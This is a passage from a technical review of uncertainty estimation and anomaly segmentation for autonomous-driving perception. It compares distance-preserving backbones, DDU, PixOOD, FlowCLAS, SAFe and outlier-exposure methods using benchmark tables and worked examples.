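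Accuracy on known classes doesn't reveal the problem. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. Both classified about 99% of the points correctly. But when plotted in two dimensions, the feature vectors of the two classes overlapped in the ordinary network and were better separated in the one with an extra layer.

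### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to train the backbone so that different inputs keep different features. Let $f$ be the backbone, $d_I$ a distance between inputs and $d_F$ a distance between feature vectors. The bi-Lipschitz condition requires, for every pair of inputs,

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2), \qquad K_L > 0.$$

The distance between two feature vectors must be at least $K_L$ times and at most $K_U$ times the distance between their inputs. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops small changes, such as camera noise, from moving the vector far.

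Residual connections are meant to supply the lower bound. A residual block computes $x' = x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $L < 1$, then for two inputs a distance $d$ apart, the values of $g$ differ by at most $Ld$, so the block's outputs are between $(1-L)d$ and $(1+L)d$ apart.

Spectral normalization keeps $L$ small. During training it estimates $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix $W$ can stretch any vector, and rescales the matrix to

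$$\hat W = c\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},$$

where the engineer chooses $c$. With $c = 1$, a matrix that triples one direction and halves another becomes a matrix that preserves the first and shrinks the second to a sixth. Spectral normalization can therefore compress distances further, and it needs the residual connection to guard against collapse.

The guarantee is weak in practice. A ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, and with $L = 0.5$ the bounds ensure only that a distance keeps at least $0.5^{16}$ of its size, or about 1/65,000. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) chose $c = 3$ by cross-validation in one experiment, and at that value the argument gives no lower bound. No backbone that reduces the number of dimensions can meet both bounds for every possible image, and a ResNet-50 reduces a 32 × 32 colour image from 3,072 numbers to a feature vector of 2,048.

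It also matters which distance the backbone preserves. Suppose a sofa changes 1% of an image's pixels by 100 brightness levels each, and a passing cloud darkens every pixel by 10 levels. The two changes are equally large in Euclidean distance, since the mean squared change is 100 in both cases. A backbone that preserved pixel distance exactly would move the features equally far for the cloud and the sofa, and a density score could respond to either.

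In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) trained several methods on handwritten digits at different constraint strengths, then tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. A stronger distance constraint did not reliably make the uncertainty scores better at separating correct from incorrect predictions. Postels and colleagues suspect that the reliance on pixel distance explains this result.

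### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, separates two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data, as when a sofa appears on the road and the network has never trained on sofas. More data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a distant dark shape that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and more training data does not remove it.

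DDU has three steps:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, using the ordinary classification loss.
2. Fit one Gaussian with its own covariance to the training features of each class, and weight the Gaussians by class frequency.
3. For each new input, compute the density of its feature vector and the entropy of its softmax probabilities, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.

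A low density means high epistemic uncertainty, so the label should not be trusted. If the density is high, the entropy measures the aleatoric uncertainty. The box with 97.6% for "car" in the earlier example has an entropy of 0.13, compared with 1.10 if the three classes were equally likely. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest flagging any input with a lower density than 99% of the training data. On a driving dataset, this threshold would flag too many rare road users, for the reasons given in the section on rare classes.

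They also changed the ResNet. Where the network halves its resolution, the standard shortcut uses only one of every four positions, so they replaced it with an average over all four. They also replaced the ReLU with a version that keeps 1% of each negative value instead of setting it to zero.

Mukhoti and colleagues use separate models for the two uncertainties because the mixture of Gaussians that gives the best class probabilities may give a poor density estimate. GMMSeg showed the same conflict on road scenes, where it detected far fewer unknown objects when its mixture was trained entirely with the classification loss.

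Three related methods build the uncertainty into the output layer. DUQ replaces the softmax with distances to a centre for each class, and constrains the backbone by penalizing the gradient with respect to the input. SNGP combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the training data. DUE also uses a Gaussian process, but approximates it with representative points instead of SNGP's random features.

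### How much of the gain comes from spectral normalization?

Mukhoti and colleagues compared a Wide-ResNet, a residual classifier, with and without spectral normalization. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unknown images. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs.

| Known / unknown | Softmax entropy, ordinary network | Density, ordinary network | Density, spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
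| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 77.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5% | 78.1% | 83.1% |

Spectral normalization added less than two points in four of the five rows and five points in the last. Accuracy stayed at 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 80.3% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, spectral normalization changed the density's AUROC by less than half a point in every comparison. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more than the normalization.

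A second experiment seems to favour the constraint more strongly, but it compares three architectures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalization. The known images were handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and the unknown images were pictures of clothing. The density's AUROC was 71.4% for LeNet (a small early network), 89.0% for VGG-16 and 99.9% for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-18 with and without the normalization, and it reached 99% in both cases.

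DDU did much worse on harder unknowns. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 59.4% when ImageNet was the known data and ImageNet-O the unknown. ImageNet-O is a set of photographs picked because classifiers mistake them for known classes. DDU beat softmax entropy (50.7%) and an ensemble of three networks (55.5%), but its score is still close to chance.

The results were also hard to reproduce. Postels and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and got AUROCs for DDU of 66.3% on SVHN and 63.8% on CIFAR-100, where Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 94.8% and 90.0%. Their SNGP scores were within about three points of those Mukhoti and colleagues reported. Their DDU network was also less accurate on the known classes, at 88.4% against 94.9%, so the training recipe differed, and DDU seems to depend heavily on it.

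### DDU in a segmenter

In a segmenter, DDU could fit a separate set of Gaussians at each image position or share one set for the whole image. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, compared the mean feature vectors of each class at widely separated pixels. The means of one class at different positions were much closer together than the means of different classes, so they fitted one Gaussian per class for all positions, which saves a lot of memory.

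The experiments used a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone on Pascal VOC photographs. The comparison methods were softmax entropy, an ensemble of three separately trained segmenters, and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs one network several times with random features switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Mean IoU is the IoU averaged over the classes.

| Method | Mean IoU | Time per image |
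|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.5% | 275 ms |
| MC dropout, five passes | 78.6% | 1,577 ms |
| Ensemble of three | 78.5% | 876 ms |
| DDU | 78.5% | 264 ms |

DDU needs one pass, so it takes about a third of the ensemble's time. It can't be faster than the segmenter it runs on, so its 11 ms lead over softmax is probably measurement noise, or the timing leaves out the density calculation.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the scores by measuring how often confident pixels were correct and how often wrong pixels were marked uncertain. DDU's density did best at most thresholds. In one image, the segmenter mislabelled a large patch, and the density was low across the whole patch while the softmax entropy was high only at the patch's edges. A density score also needs to be low across the whole of an unfamiliar object, but the study included no unknown classes, so it did not test this.

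It also provides little evidence about distance preservation. The published training settings don't include spectral normalization, and DDU and plain softmax have identical mean IoU, which suggests that both rows came from one ordinary segmenter. If so, the good result came from fitting Gaussians to features with no distance-preserving constraint.

### Corrupted Cityscapes images and a simulated dusk

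Postels and colleagues tested the constraint on road scenes. They trained segmenters with a residual backbone and applied DDU, SNGP and MIR. MIR instead avoids collapse by adding a decoder that must reconstruct the input image from the features, then fits Gaussians as DDU does. DUQ failed to converge on this task.

The first test used Cityscapes images with added corruptions, such as noise and motion blur, at several severities. The second, CARLA-C, used images from a driving simulator. The training images were set at midday. In the test images, the sun was lowered in steps to 5 degrees below the horizon, and rain was added in four steps. Both tests contain only known classes, so they cover only covariate shift. The AUROC measures how well a score separates correctly labelled pixels from incorrect ones, and the mean IoU is for uncorrupted images.

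| Method | Cityscapes, mean IoU | Corrupted Cityscapes, AUROC | CARLA, mean IoU | CARLA-C, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 50.3% | 81.5% | 42.2% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 50.6% | 84.6% | 41.0% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 52.5% | 83.5% | 42.8% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 51.9% | 83.3% | 42.4% | 85.3% |
| MIR | 50.4% | 72.9% | 41.2% | 74.4% |
| DDU | 50.5% | 73.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |

DDU's density was 8 points worse than softmax entropy on corrupted Cityscapes and below chance on CARLA-C, where misclassified pixels tended to look slightly more familiar than correctly classified ones. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only one of these methods that consistently beats softmax entropy, but in their own CARLA-C results it was a tenth of a point worse.

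Their explanation is that a feature vector contains much information unrelated to whether the label is right. For example, road pixels vary little in midday training images, so their Gaussian is narrow, and a wet road at dusk may lie many standard deviations from its mean even though the segmenter still labels it correctly.

The test is somewhat unfair to DDU because Postels and colleagues scored the density alone, whereas DDU relies on softmax entropy to find ambiguous pixels, such as those on object boundaries, and many errors are at such pixels. But Mukhoti and colleagues also scored the density against errors, and it did best on photographs much like the training data. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so the change in conditions may not be the only reason their results differ. Density may still be useful as one input among several, as Beemelmanns and colleagues found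 when they moved their camera-based 3D detector to a new city.

The constraint did little harm to accuracy. SNGP gained 1.6 points of mean IoU on Cityscapes, and DDU lost 1.4 on CARLA. But these are weak segmenters. The DeepLabv3+ that Henriksson and colleagues tested reached an IoU of 81.0% on Cityscapes, and the constraint might reduce accuracy more in a network that strong.

Distance-preserving methods slow down training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, the ordinary network took 1.14 ms per training image, compared with 2.26 ms for DDU, 2.47 ms for SNGP and 3.68 ms for DUQ. At test time, the ordinary network took 0.36 ms per image, compared with 0.49 ms for DDU and 5.17 ms for ten passes of MC dropout.

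None of these experiments uses real unknown objects in the road to compare the same segmenter with and without the distance-preserving constraint. That comparison would show whether a carmaker should retrain its backbone.

### Learned prototypes instead of a constraint

Franchi and colleagues object to spectral normalization in segmenters because it requires a fixed input size, whereas segmentation usually runs on large images of varying size. Postels and colleagues did train segmenters with spectral normalization, so this requirement doesn't always rule it out. Franchi and colleagues also doubt that preserving pixel distance is worthwhile, because distances in very high dimensions are a poor measure of similarity.

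LDU leaves the backbone unconstrained and adds a layer of trainable prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ just before the output layer. For each feature vector $z$, the prototype layer computes the cosine similarity to every prototype, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The output layer turns these similarities into class scores, and a small second network uses the same similarities to predict the size of the segmenter's error. Extra losses push the prototypes apart and encourage each feature vector to spread its similarity across several of them.

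Franchi and colleagues report results competitive with ensembles on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Their score is a learned error estimate rather than a density, and it is trained only with errors made on known data. A sofa whose backbone features resemble a car's may therefore still get a low predicted error.

### Taking features from an earlier layer

Retraining is unnecessary if an earlier layer still has the information that the last one loses. The probabilistic skip connections of Jimenez and Katzfuss use this idea. They measure two quantities at each layer of a finished classifier. One is the share of the features' variance that lies within classes,

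$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance around the class means and $\Sigma_T$ the covariance around the overall mean. A share near zero means that all cars, for example, have nearly the same vector. The other is the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. They choose the most accurate layer whose within-class share is above 0.2, compress its features to fewer dimensions, and fit Gaussians to the result.

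In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed the drop below 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the drop came earlier, but some layers before the drop classified about as well as the final layer.

On the digits-and-clothing test, the earlier layer raised VGG-16's AUROC from 93% to 100%. DDU's constraint can't be applied to VGG-16, which has no residual connections. ResNet-18 scored 99% with every variant, so its results couldn't show a benefit. On CIFAR-10, the new layer lowered a Wide-ResNet's accuracy by 0.2 points and cut its calibration error from 2.3% to 0.5%, compared with 2.2% under spectral normalization.

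The selection rule uses only known classes. A layer can preserve the differences between cars and still give a sofa a car's vector, so a within-class share above 0.2 does not guarantee that unknown objects can be told apart from known ones. Jimenez and Katzfuss tested on small images, not on road scenes. The closest evidence from driving is PLUM, whose distances on backbone features beat the standard Mahalanobis score on BDD100K, although some of that gain comes from comparing boxes of similar size. Another way to avoid collapse is to use features from a large general-purpose model with frozen weights, so that training on a few driving classes cannot erase what the model has learned about other objects, such as sofas.

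## Do frozen foundation-model features give better density scores?

Frozen foundation-model features probably give better density scores, but the gain is hard to isolate. Density scores on features from these large general-purpose vision models now outperform those on a driving segmenter's own features, but the best methods also use pasted outlier objects or a second large model that outlines objects. The slowest of these methods takes almost eight seconds per image.

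Engineers leave the large model's weights unchanged ("frozen"), pass the Cityscapes training images through it and fit a density to the resulting vectors. Most of the studies use DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images. These models are trained to produce matching features for differently cropped and recoloured views of the same image and to predict the features of hidden patches.

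### What training without driving labels keeps

Feature collapse should be less of a problem in DINOv2 than in a 19-class segmenter. DINOv2 is trained without class labels to match views of the same image, and doing this across many millions of varied images requires features that separate far more than 19 kinds of things.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compared backbones by fitting a separate normalizing flow to each one's features, using only known Cityscapes patches. (It is a different method from the SAFE of Wilson and colleagues, which trains a classifier for detector boxes.) The table averages AP and FPR95 over RoadAnomaly and the validation images of Fishyscapes Static and Lost and Found. Anomalous pixels are the positives here and in the rest of this section.

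| Training of the backbone | Network | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | Swin-L (transformer) | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet, with labels | ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 51.9% | 17.7% |
| DINOv3 | ConvNeXt-L | 68.7% | 7.8% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L (transformer) | 74.3% | 8.8% |
| DINOv3 | ViT-L | 77.5% | 3.4% |

The two ConvNeXt-L rows are the fairest comparison because only the training differs. DINOv3 training raises AP by 16.8 points there. Swin-L and the DINOv3 ViT-L differ in both training and architecture, so the 50-point gap between them can't be attributed to training alone.

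Training without labels is probably not the main cause, because DINOv3 also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. *FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) compared backbones in a method that trains its flow with outliers. On Lost and Found, a transformer trained without labels on ImageNet reached an AP of 15.0%, while a nearly identical one from DINOv2, trained on a much larger collection, reached 81.0%.

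Swin-L with ImageNet labels reached 84.5% in the same test but ranked last in the table above. The two studies used different flows, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Swin-L's features contain information that separates unknown objects from known ones. A flow trained only on known patches may not capture that information.

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on driving labels erases that information, as it should in theory. After fine-tuning on Cityscapes, Swin-L's AP on Lost and Found fell from 84.5% to 69.5%, but its FPR95 improved from 12.2% to 5.6%, and both metrics improved on RoadAnomaly. The larger DINOv2 model's results barely changed.

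### PixOOD: representative vectors for each class

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), in *PixOOD*, use no outliers in training, because in their view any stand-in for the unknown already assumes what anomalies look like. They extended a method for whole images from *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023). PixOOD works in five steps:

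1. A frozen DINOv2 ViT-L turns each image patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. For each class, an algorithm finds up to 1,000 representative vectors. One mean per class is too crude at this scale, since a wheel and a windscreen both belong to "car".
3. A small two-layer classifier learns the 19 classes from the same vectors.
4. Each patch now has two numbers per class: the classifier's raw score and the distance to the nearest representative. PixOOD fits a Gaussian to these pairs for the known patches, and assumes a very wide Gaussian for unknown ones.
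5. The ratio of the two densities determines the anomaly score.

The second step minimizes

$$L = \frac1N\sum_i\sum_k w_{ik}\left(\frac{d(x_i,c_k)}{\beta_k} + \log\beta_k\right),$$

where $d(x_i,c_k)$ is the distance from training vector $x_i$ to representative $c_k$. The weights $w_{ik}$ spread each vector over several representatives at first and gradually concentrate on the nearest. The scale $\beta_k$ adapts to the region: for fixed weights, the best value is the average distance of the vectors that belong to $c_k$. Without the logarithm, the loss would fall to zero as $\beta_k$ grew without limit. The algorithm also moves any representative that attracts too few vectors, so that each covers a similar share of the data. Representatives are then close together where training vectors are common, and the distance to the nearest one serves as a rough inverse of density.

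If the fitted Gaussian describes known patches well, a threshold at a final score of 0.97 would reject 3% of them.

The extended version of *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) tested each part of the method on three datasets, counting only pixels on the road. The AP was 88.1% with one representative per class, 94.1% with up to 200 and 94.8% with up to 1,000.

Those figures come from a score that measures only how closely a patch resembles road or sidewalk. It works for detecting obstacles on the road, but its AP on the whole image was 25.8%, because buildings and trees don't look like road. The extended version therefore adds a unified model with one score for all classes, which reached 76.8% on the whole image and 87.1% on the road.

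PixOOD also responds to covariate shift. It flagged mountains, a convertible with its roof down and a city view, none of which appear in Cityscapes. Vojíř and colleagues accept this, because they built the method to detect anything unlike the training data, even an unusual car. In tests on Indian roads, replacing Indian training images with Cityscapes lowered the AP only from 93.1% to 92.3% on the road surface, but the unified model's AP on the whole image fell from 50.5% to 26.6%.

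### Patches and small objects

A vision transformer computes one vector per patch, and patches are large compared with distant obstacles. PixOOD shrinks Cityscapes images to 1,792 pixels wide and uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so each patch covers 16 × 16 pixels of the original image. A box 30 cm wide and 50 metres ahead is about 14 pixels wide in the original image, narrower than one patch.

Vojíř and colleagues interpolate the vectors to a finer grid before scoring them. AP on the road rose from 92.1% without interpolation to 94.2% at twice the resolution and 94.8% at seven times. The time for an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels rose from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds. Interpolation can sharpen an obstacle's outline, but it can't recover an obstacle that the patch vector didn't capture.

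Patches on class boundaries mix two classes. PixOOD trains its density model only on patches where more than 90% of the labels agree, which gave an AP 0.6 points higher than a 50% threshold. At test time it has to score every patch, and the per-class version regularly raises false alarms along the boundaries.

### FlowCLAS: a flow that also trains on outliers

FlowCLAS applies a normalizing flow to DINOv2 features. In its main version, Lee, Leveugle and colleagues first fine-tune DINOv2 to segment Cityscapes and only then freeze it, so these features have had some driving labels. Training the flow combines several objectives:

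1. Objects cut from MS-COCO photographs go into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions.
2. A likelihood loss raises the density of the unaltered locations.
3. A contrastive loss pulls together the flow's outputs for known locations, does the same for outliers, and pushes the two groups apart.
4. A small extra head learns the 19 classes from the flow's outputs.

For an output $u$, a partner $u^+$ from its own group and several $u^-$ from the other group, the contrastive loss is

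$$-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot u^+/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot u^+/\tau}+\sum e^{u\cdot u^-/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.13.$$

The vectors have unit length, so their dot products measure similarity. When a vector is compared with its partner and one vector from the other group, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, give a loss of 0.002. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69.

At test time, FlowCLAS scores each location by the Gaussian density of the flow's output. It omits the determinant from the change-of-variables formula, so the score is not the density of the DINOv2 vector. Because the Gaussian is the same for every location, the score ranks locations as a Mahalanobis distance in the flow's learned space would.

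The next table gives AP and FPR95 for a smaller DINOv2 model fine-tuned on Cityscapes.

| Training of the flow | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of known features | 62.6% / 7.2% | 57.8% / 23.7% |
| Segmentation into 19 classes, no outliers | 13.0% / 66.3% | 48.1% / 59.8% |
| Outliers, with a loss that lowers their likelihood | 77.9% / 2.9% | 87.5% / 9.9% |
| Outliers, contrastive loss | 79.6% / 1.6% | 88.4% / 5.5% |
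| Outliers, contrastive loss and 19 classes | 80.7% / 1.4% | 90.6% / 5.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the outliers, and the choice of loss matters much less. The second row is the clearest evidence in these studies that learning known classes can make a density estimate worse, as it did in GMMSeg.

Strong features also don't make up for a poor density model. FastFlow, an older flow built for industrial inspection, had an AP of 8.9% on Lost and Found with the larger fine-tuned DINOv2 model. On simulated images from a space station, replacing FastFlow's standard backbone with DINOv2 lowered the AP from 29.2% to 13.5%. Lee, Leveugle and colleagues suspect that the distribution of the richer features is too complex for the flow to learn.

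The last step smooths the scores using object outlines from SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3. Within each outline, it finds the most common range of scores and replaces scores outside that range with the range's average. This raised the full method's AP on Lost and Found from 86.1% to 88.8%.

### SAFe: three class-conditional flows

SAFe, by Delić and colleagues, goes back to density estimation without outliers. It takes three feature maps from two frozen DINOv3 backbones: the last layer of a ViT-L and the last two stages of a ConvNeXt-L. The ViT combines information from the whole image, which helps with large objects, and the convolutional network keeps more local detail. These maps are no finer than PixOOD's, with one vector per 16 × 16 pixels for two of them and per 32 × 32 for the third.

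Each map has its own normalizing flow, which processes every location separately. Its coupling layers take a learned class vector as an additional input, and each class has its own Gaussian at the output. This generalizes the one-Gaussian-per-class model, because the flow can transform the features differently for each class. Training maximizes the likelihood of known patches, again only those where one label covers more than 90% of the patch.

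At test time the class is unknown, so SAFe evaluates the flow for all 19 classes and computes the marginal likelihood, weighting each class by its share of the training data, as a Gaussian mixture does. The classes share most of the flow's weights, which may help rare classes as a pooled covariance does, but Delić and colleagues report no results by class.

The three flows produce densities on different scales, so SAFe normalizes each map before adding them. It subtracts the median and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For example, if five patches have log densities of 105, 100, 95, 90 and −900, where the last belongs to an unknown object, the median is 95 and the median absolute deviation is 5. The unknown patch then gets −199, and the known ones get values between −1 and 2. Normalizing with the mean (−102) and standard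 deviation (about 399) would give the unknown patch only −2.0 and all the known ones about 0.5. The anomaly score is the negative sum of the three normalized maps.

Delić and colleagues tested these choices on the three datasets of the backbone table, without SAM 3.

- Without class information, the flow on the last ConvNeXt stage had an AP of 58.0%. With it, the AP was 68.7%. Replacing the learned class vectors with fixed codes gave 64.9%.
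- The ViT map alone reached 77.5%, the two ConvNeXt maps together 75.9%, and all three 82.5%.

The layers and the size of the flows were chosen on these same datasets, so the figures may overstate how well the final configuration performs. Results also vary widely around the average, from 97.5% on Static, where the objects are pasted in, to 60.4% on Lost and Found.

### Averaging scores over SAM 3 segments

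Because the flows score each location alone, parts of one object can get very different scores. SAFe fixes this with SAM 3, which it first prompts with a regular grid of points to get object outlines (masks). With $s_n$ the average anomaly score inside mask $n$ and $M_n$ the mask's confidence at each pixel, the new score is

$$S_{\text{seg}} = \frac{\sum_n s_n M_n}{\sum_n M_n}.$$

If a sofa covers ten cells, six scoring 8 and four scoring 1, averaging over a mask that fits the sofa gives every cell 5.2. But if SAM 3 puts the road and a small obstacle in a single mask, with 99 cells at 0 and one at 8, averaging drops the obstacle's score to 0.08.

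SAFe then prompts SAM 3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives every pixel in those regions the image's lowest anomaly score. This removes false alarms such as a drawing on the road. Cars and pedestrians keep their original scores.

| SAFe, AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Densities only | 89.7% / 7.6% | 60.4% / 2.5% |
| With averaging over segments | 92.7% / 7.7% | 77.2% / 6.7% |
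| With averaging and suppression | 93.7% / 5.8% | 81.3% / 11.0% |

On Lost and Found, the AP rose by 21 points, but the FPR95 more than quadrupled to 11.0%. At that rate, catching 95% of the anomalous pixels means flagging about 230,000 ordinary pixels per frame, up from 52,000. Delić and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile. Suppression only lowers scores, and lowering the scores of ordinary pixels can't raise the false-positive rate. The second increase, from 6.7% to 11.0%, must therefore have happened because SAM 3 included parts of some real obstacles in the known surfaces. If it segmented a sheet of plywood as road, for example, SAFe would give the plywood an anomaly score as low as any in the frame.

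The SAM 3 steps also improve other methods. They raised the AP of PixOOD's earlier version on Lost and Found from 40.6% to 73.1%, above the AP of SAFe's densities alone. Much of SAFe's success, including its lead on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, therefore comes from locating object boundaries.

Without outliers or SAM, the unified PixOOD had an AP of 69.4% on Lost and Found, compared with 43.5% on the same images for GMMSeg, which learned its features from Cityscapes. On RoadAnomaly, PixOOD reached 84.1%, and the best nearest-neighbour result of Galesso and colleagues was 79.8%, so the newer features helped less there than one might expect from the backbone table.

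SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process a 2,048 × 1,024 image on a workstation graphics card, and SAM 3 accounts for three quarters of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in 7.7 seconds, and would still travel 27 metres in the 1.9 seconds that remain without SAM 3. The method can therefore sort recorded drives for later labelling, but it is too slow to give warnings in a moving car. Its three flows add 258 million trained parameters to the frozen models.

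### What does a monitor built on another network measure?

A density fitted to DINOv3 features indicates whether an image region resembles the Cityscapes training data in DINOv3's feature space, but the car's segmenter may use quite different features.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that access to a network's internal layers is impractical in automated cars, whereas a monitor with its own features works with any perception network. Such a monitor also doesn't inherit the blind spots that feature collapse causes in the perception network.

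The drawback is that an input can be unusual for one network but not for the other. The segmenter may label the open convertible correctly while the monitor raises an alarm. It is more dangerous for the segmenter to fail without an alarm. DINO-style training makes features less sensitive to colour changes, so a fault in the camera's colours might barely change the monitor's density even as the segmenter starts to fail.

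Keser and colleagues checked whether such a monitor helps a separate network. They scored whole images, and features from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, worked better than those from DINOv2. As they discarded more of the lowest-scoring images, segmenters did better on the rest. This shows that the monitor can identify difficult images, but fog and darkness are difficult for most segmenters, so any score that detects these conditions would probably pass this test. A stricter test would measure how often the monitor gives low density to pixels that a particular segmenter labels wrongly with high confidence.

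Using the segmenter's own features wouldn't guarantee a better result, as Postels and colleagues found in their road-scene tests.

An engineer could also remove the mismatch by using the frozen features for segmentation too. SAFe can already do this by applying Bayes' rule to its class densities, but the resulting labels are less accurate. On Indian road scenes, with Indian training images, its mean IoU on the known classes was 64.5%, compared with 73.8% for the best segmenter in the same test.

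## Do density scores match anomaly heads trained on outlier images?

On the road surface, density scores match anomaly heads trained on outlier images, and they do better when the country changes. Over the whole image, networks trained on outliers usually rank the clear cases more accurately, but they miss some objects so completely that no usable threshold recovers them. Some of the newest density method's apparent lead comes from SAM 3, which helps its rivals too.

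### Training on pasted objects

An anomaly head is a network output trained to separate known from unknown pixels, which requires examples of the unknown. Outlier exposure supplies substitutes for those examples. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes the usual method, in which engineers cut objects out of a general photo collection such as MS-COCO or ADE20K, paste them into Cityscapes images, and train the segmenter to react to the pasted pixels.

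Known pixels keep the ordinary classification loss. For pasted pixels, an early method called Meta-OoD maximizes the entropy of the softmax. A standard loss for this over $K$ classes is

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k,$$

which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. For the earlier box with 97.6% for "car", 1.8% for "person" and 0.7% for "bicycle", the loss is 3.03. With a third for each class it is 1.10. Training therefore teaches the network to be unsure about pasted objects. VOS trains a detector in a similar way, but its outliers are sampled vectors, whereas these have real pixels and outlines.

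A network trained on outlier images may learn to recognize the pasted objects, or the pasting itself, instead of unfamiliarity. This is a particular risk with Fishyscapes Static because its pasted objects come from Pascal VOC, and MS-COCO contains all 20 Pascal VOC classes. Yan and Elger attribute the dominance of outlier-trained methods on Static to its synthetic nature. In their table, PEBAL, which trains on outliers, has an AP of 92.1% on Static, 58.8% on Lost and Found and 45.1% on RoadAnomaly. MaxLogit, which uses the highest raw class score and no outliers, has 28.0%, 18.8% and 24.4%. PEBAL's lead shrinks from 64 points on Static's pasted objects to 21 on RoadAnomaly's web photographs, but those photographs also differ from Cityscapes in scenery.

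A cleaner test compares one method trained with and without outlier images. Galesso and colleagues list both variants of RbA, a segmenter-based method described below. Anomalous pixels are the positives for FPR95 throughout this section.

| RbA, AP / FPR95 | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 59.1% / 17.7% | 75.5% / 3.5% |
| Lost and Found | 61.0% / 10.6% | 70.8% / 6.3% |
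| RoadAnomaly | 78.5% / 11.8% | 85.4% / 6.9% |
| SMIYC AnomalyTrack | 86.1% / 15.9% | 94.5% / 4.6% |
| SMIYC ObstacleTrack | 87.9% / 3.3% | 95.1% / 0.1% |

The gain is largest on the pasted test, which is consistent with the worry. But training on outliers also adds 7 to 10 points of AP on the four sets of real images, so the network must learn something that transfers to objects that were not pasted in.

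### Anomaly heads on pixels and on masks

PEBAL and DenseHybrid, both from 2022, give each pixel an anomaly score. PEBAL adds an "abstain" class to the segmenter and trains it to assign high energy to outlier pixels. DenseHybrid combines a density estimate with a classifier that separates known from outlier pixels, so it is partly a density method.

Most later rivals build on Mask2Former. Its decoder has, for example, 100 learned queries. Query $i$ outputs a probability $p_i(k)$ for each class $k$ and a soft mask $m_i(x)$, the probability that pixel $x$ belongs to its region. Mask2Anomaly turns these into an anomaly score that can be written as

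$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i(x).$$

In *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues count a pixel as unknown when every known class rejects it. EAM computes an anomaly score for each mask and combines the scores at each pixel. UNO adds a class for outliers and combines its probability with the network's uncertainty about the known classes, so a pixel can score high for either reason. All three methods can use outliers, and RbA and EAM also have published variants without them.

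Scoring whole masks gives smooth results inside an object, but it can also miss the whole object. Suppose one query covers every pixel of a sofa with a mask probability of 0.95 and labels it "car" with a probability of 0.95. The "car" score, summed over queries, is then at least 0.90, so every sofa pixel gets an anomaly score of at most 0.10. Detecting the sofa requires a threshold so low that many ordinary pixels exceed it.

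### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood-ratio methods join a density to outlier exposure. They learn one distribution for known features and one for proxy outliers, and score a vector by

$$\log p_{\text{out}}(z) - \log p_{\text{in}}(z).$$

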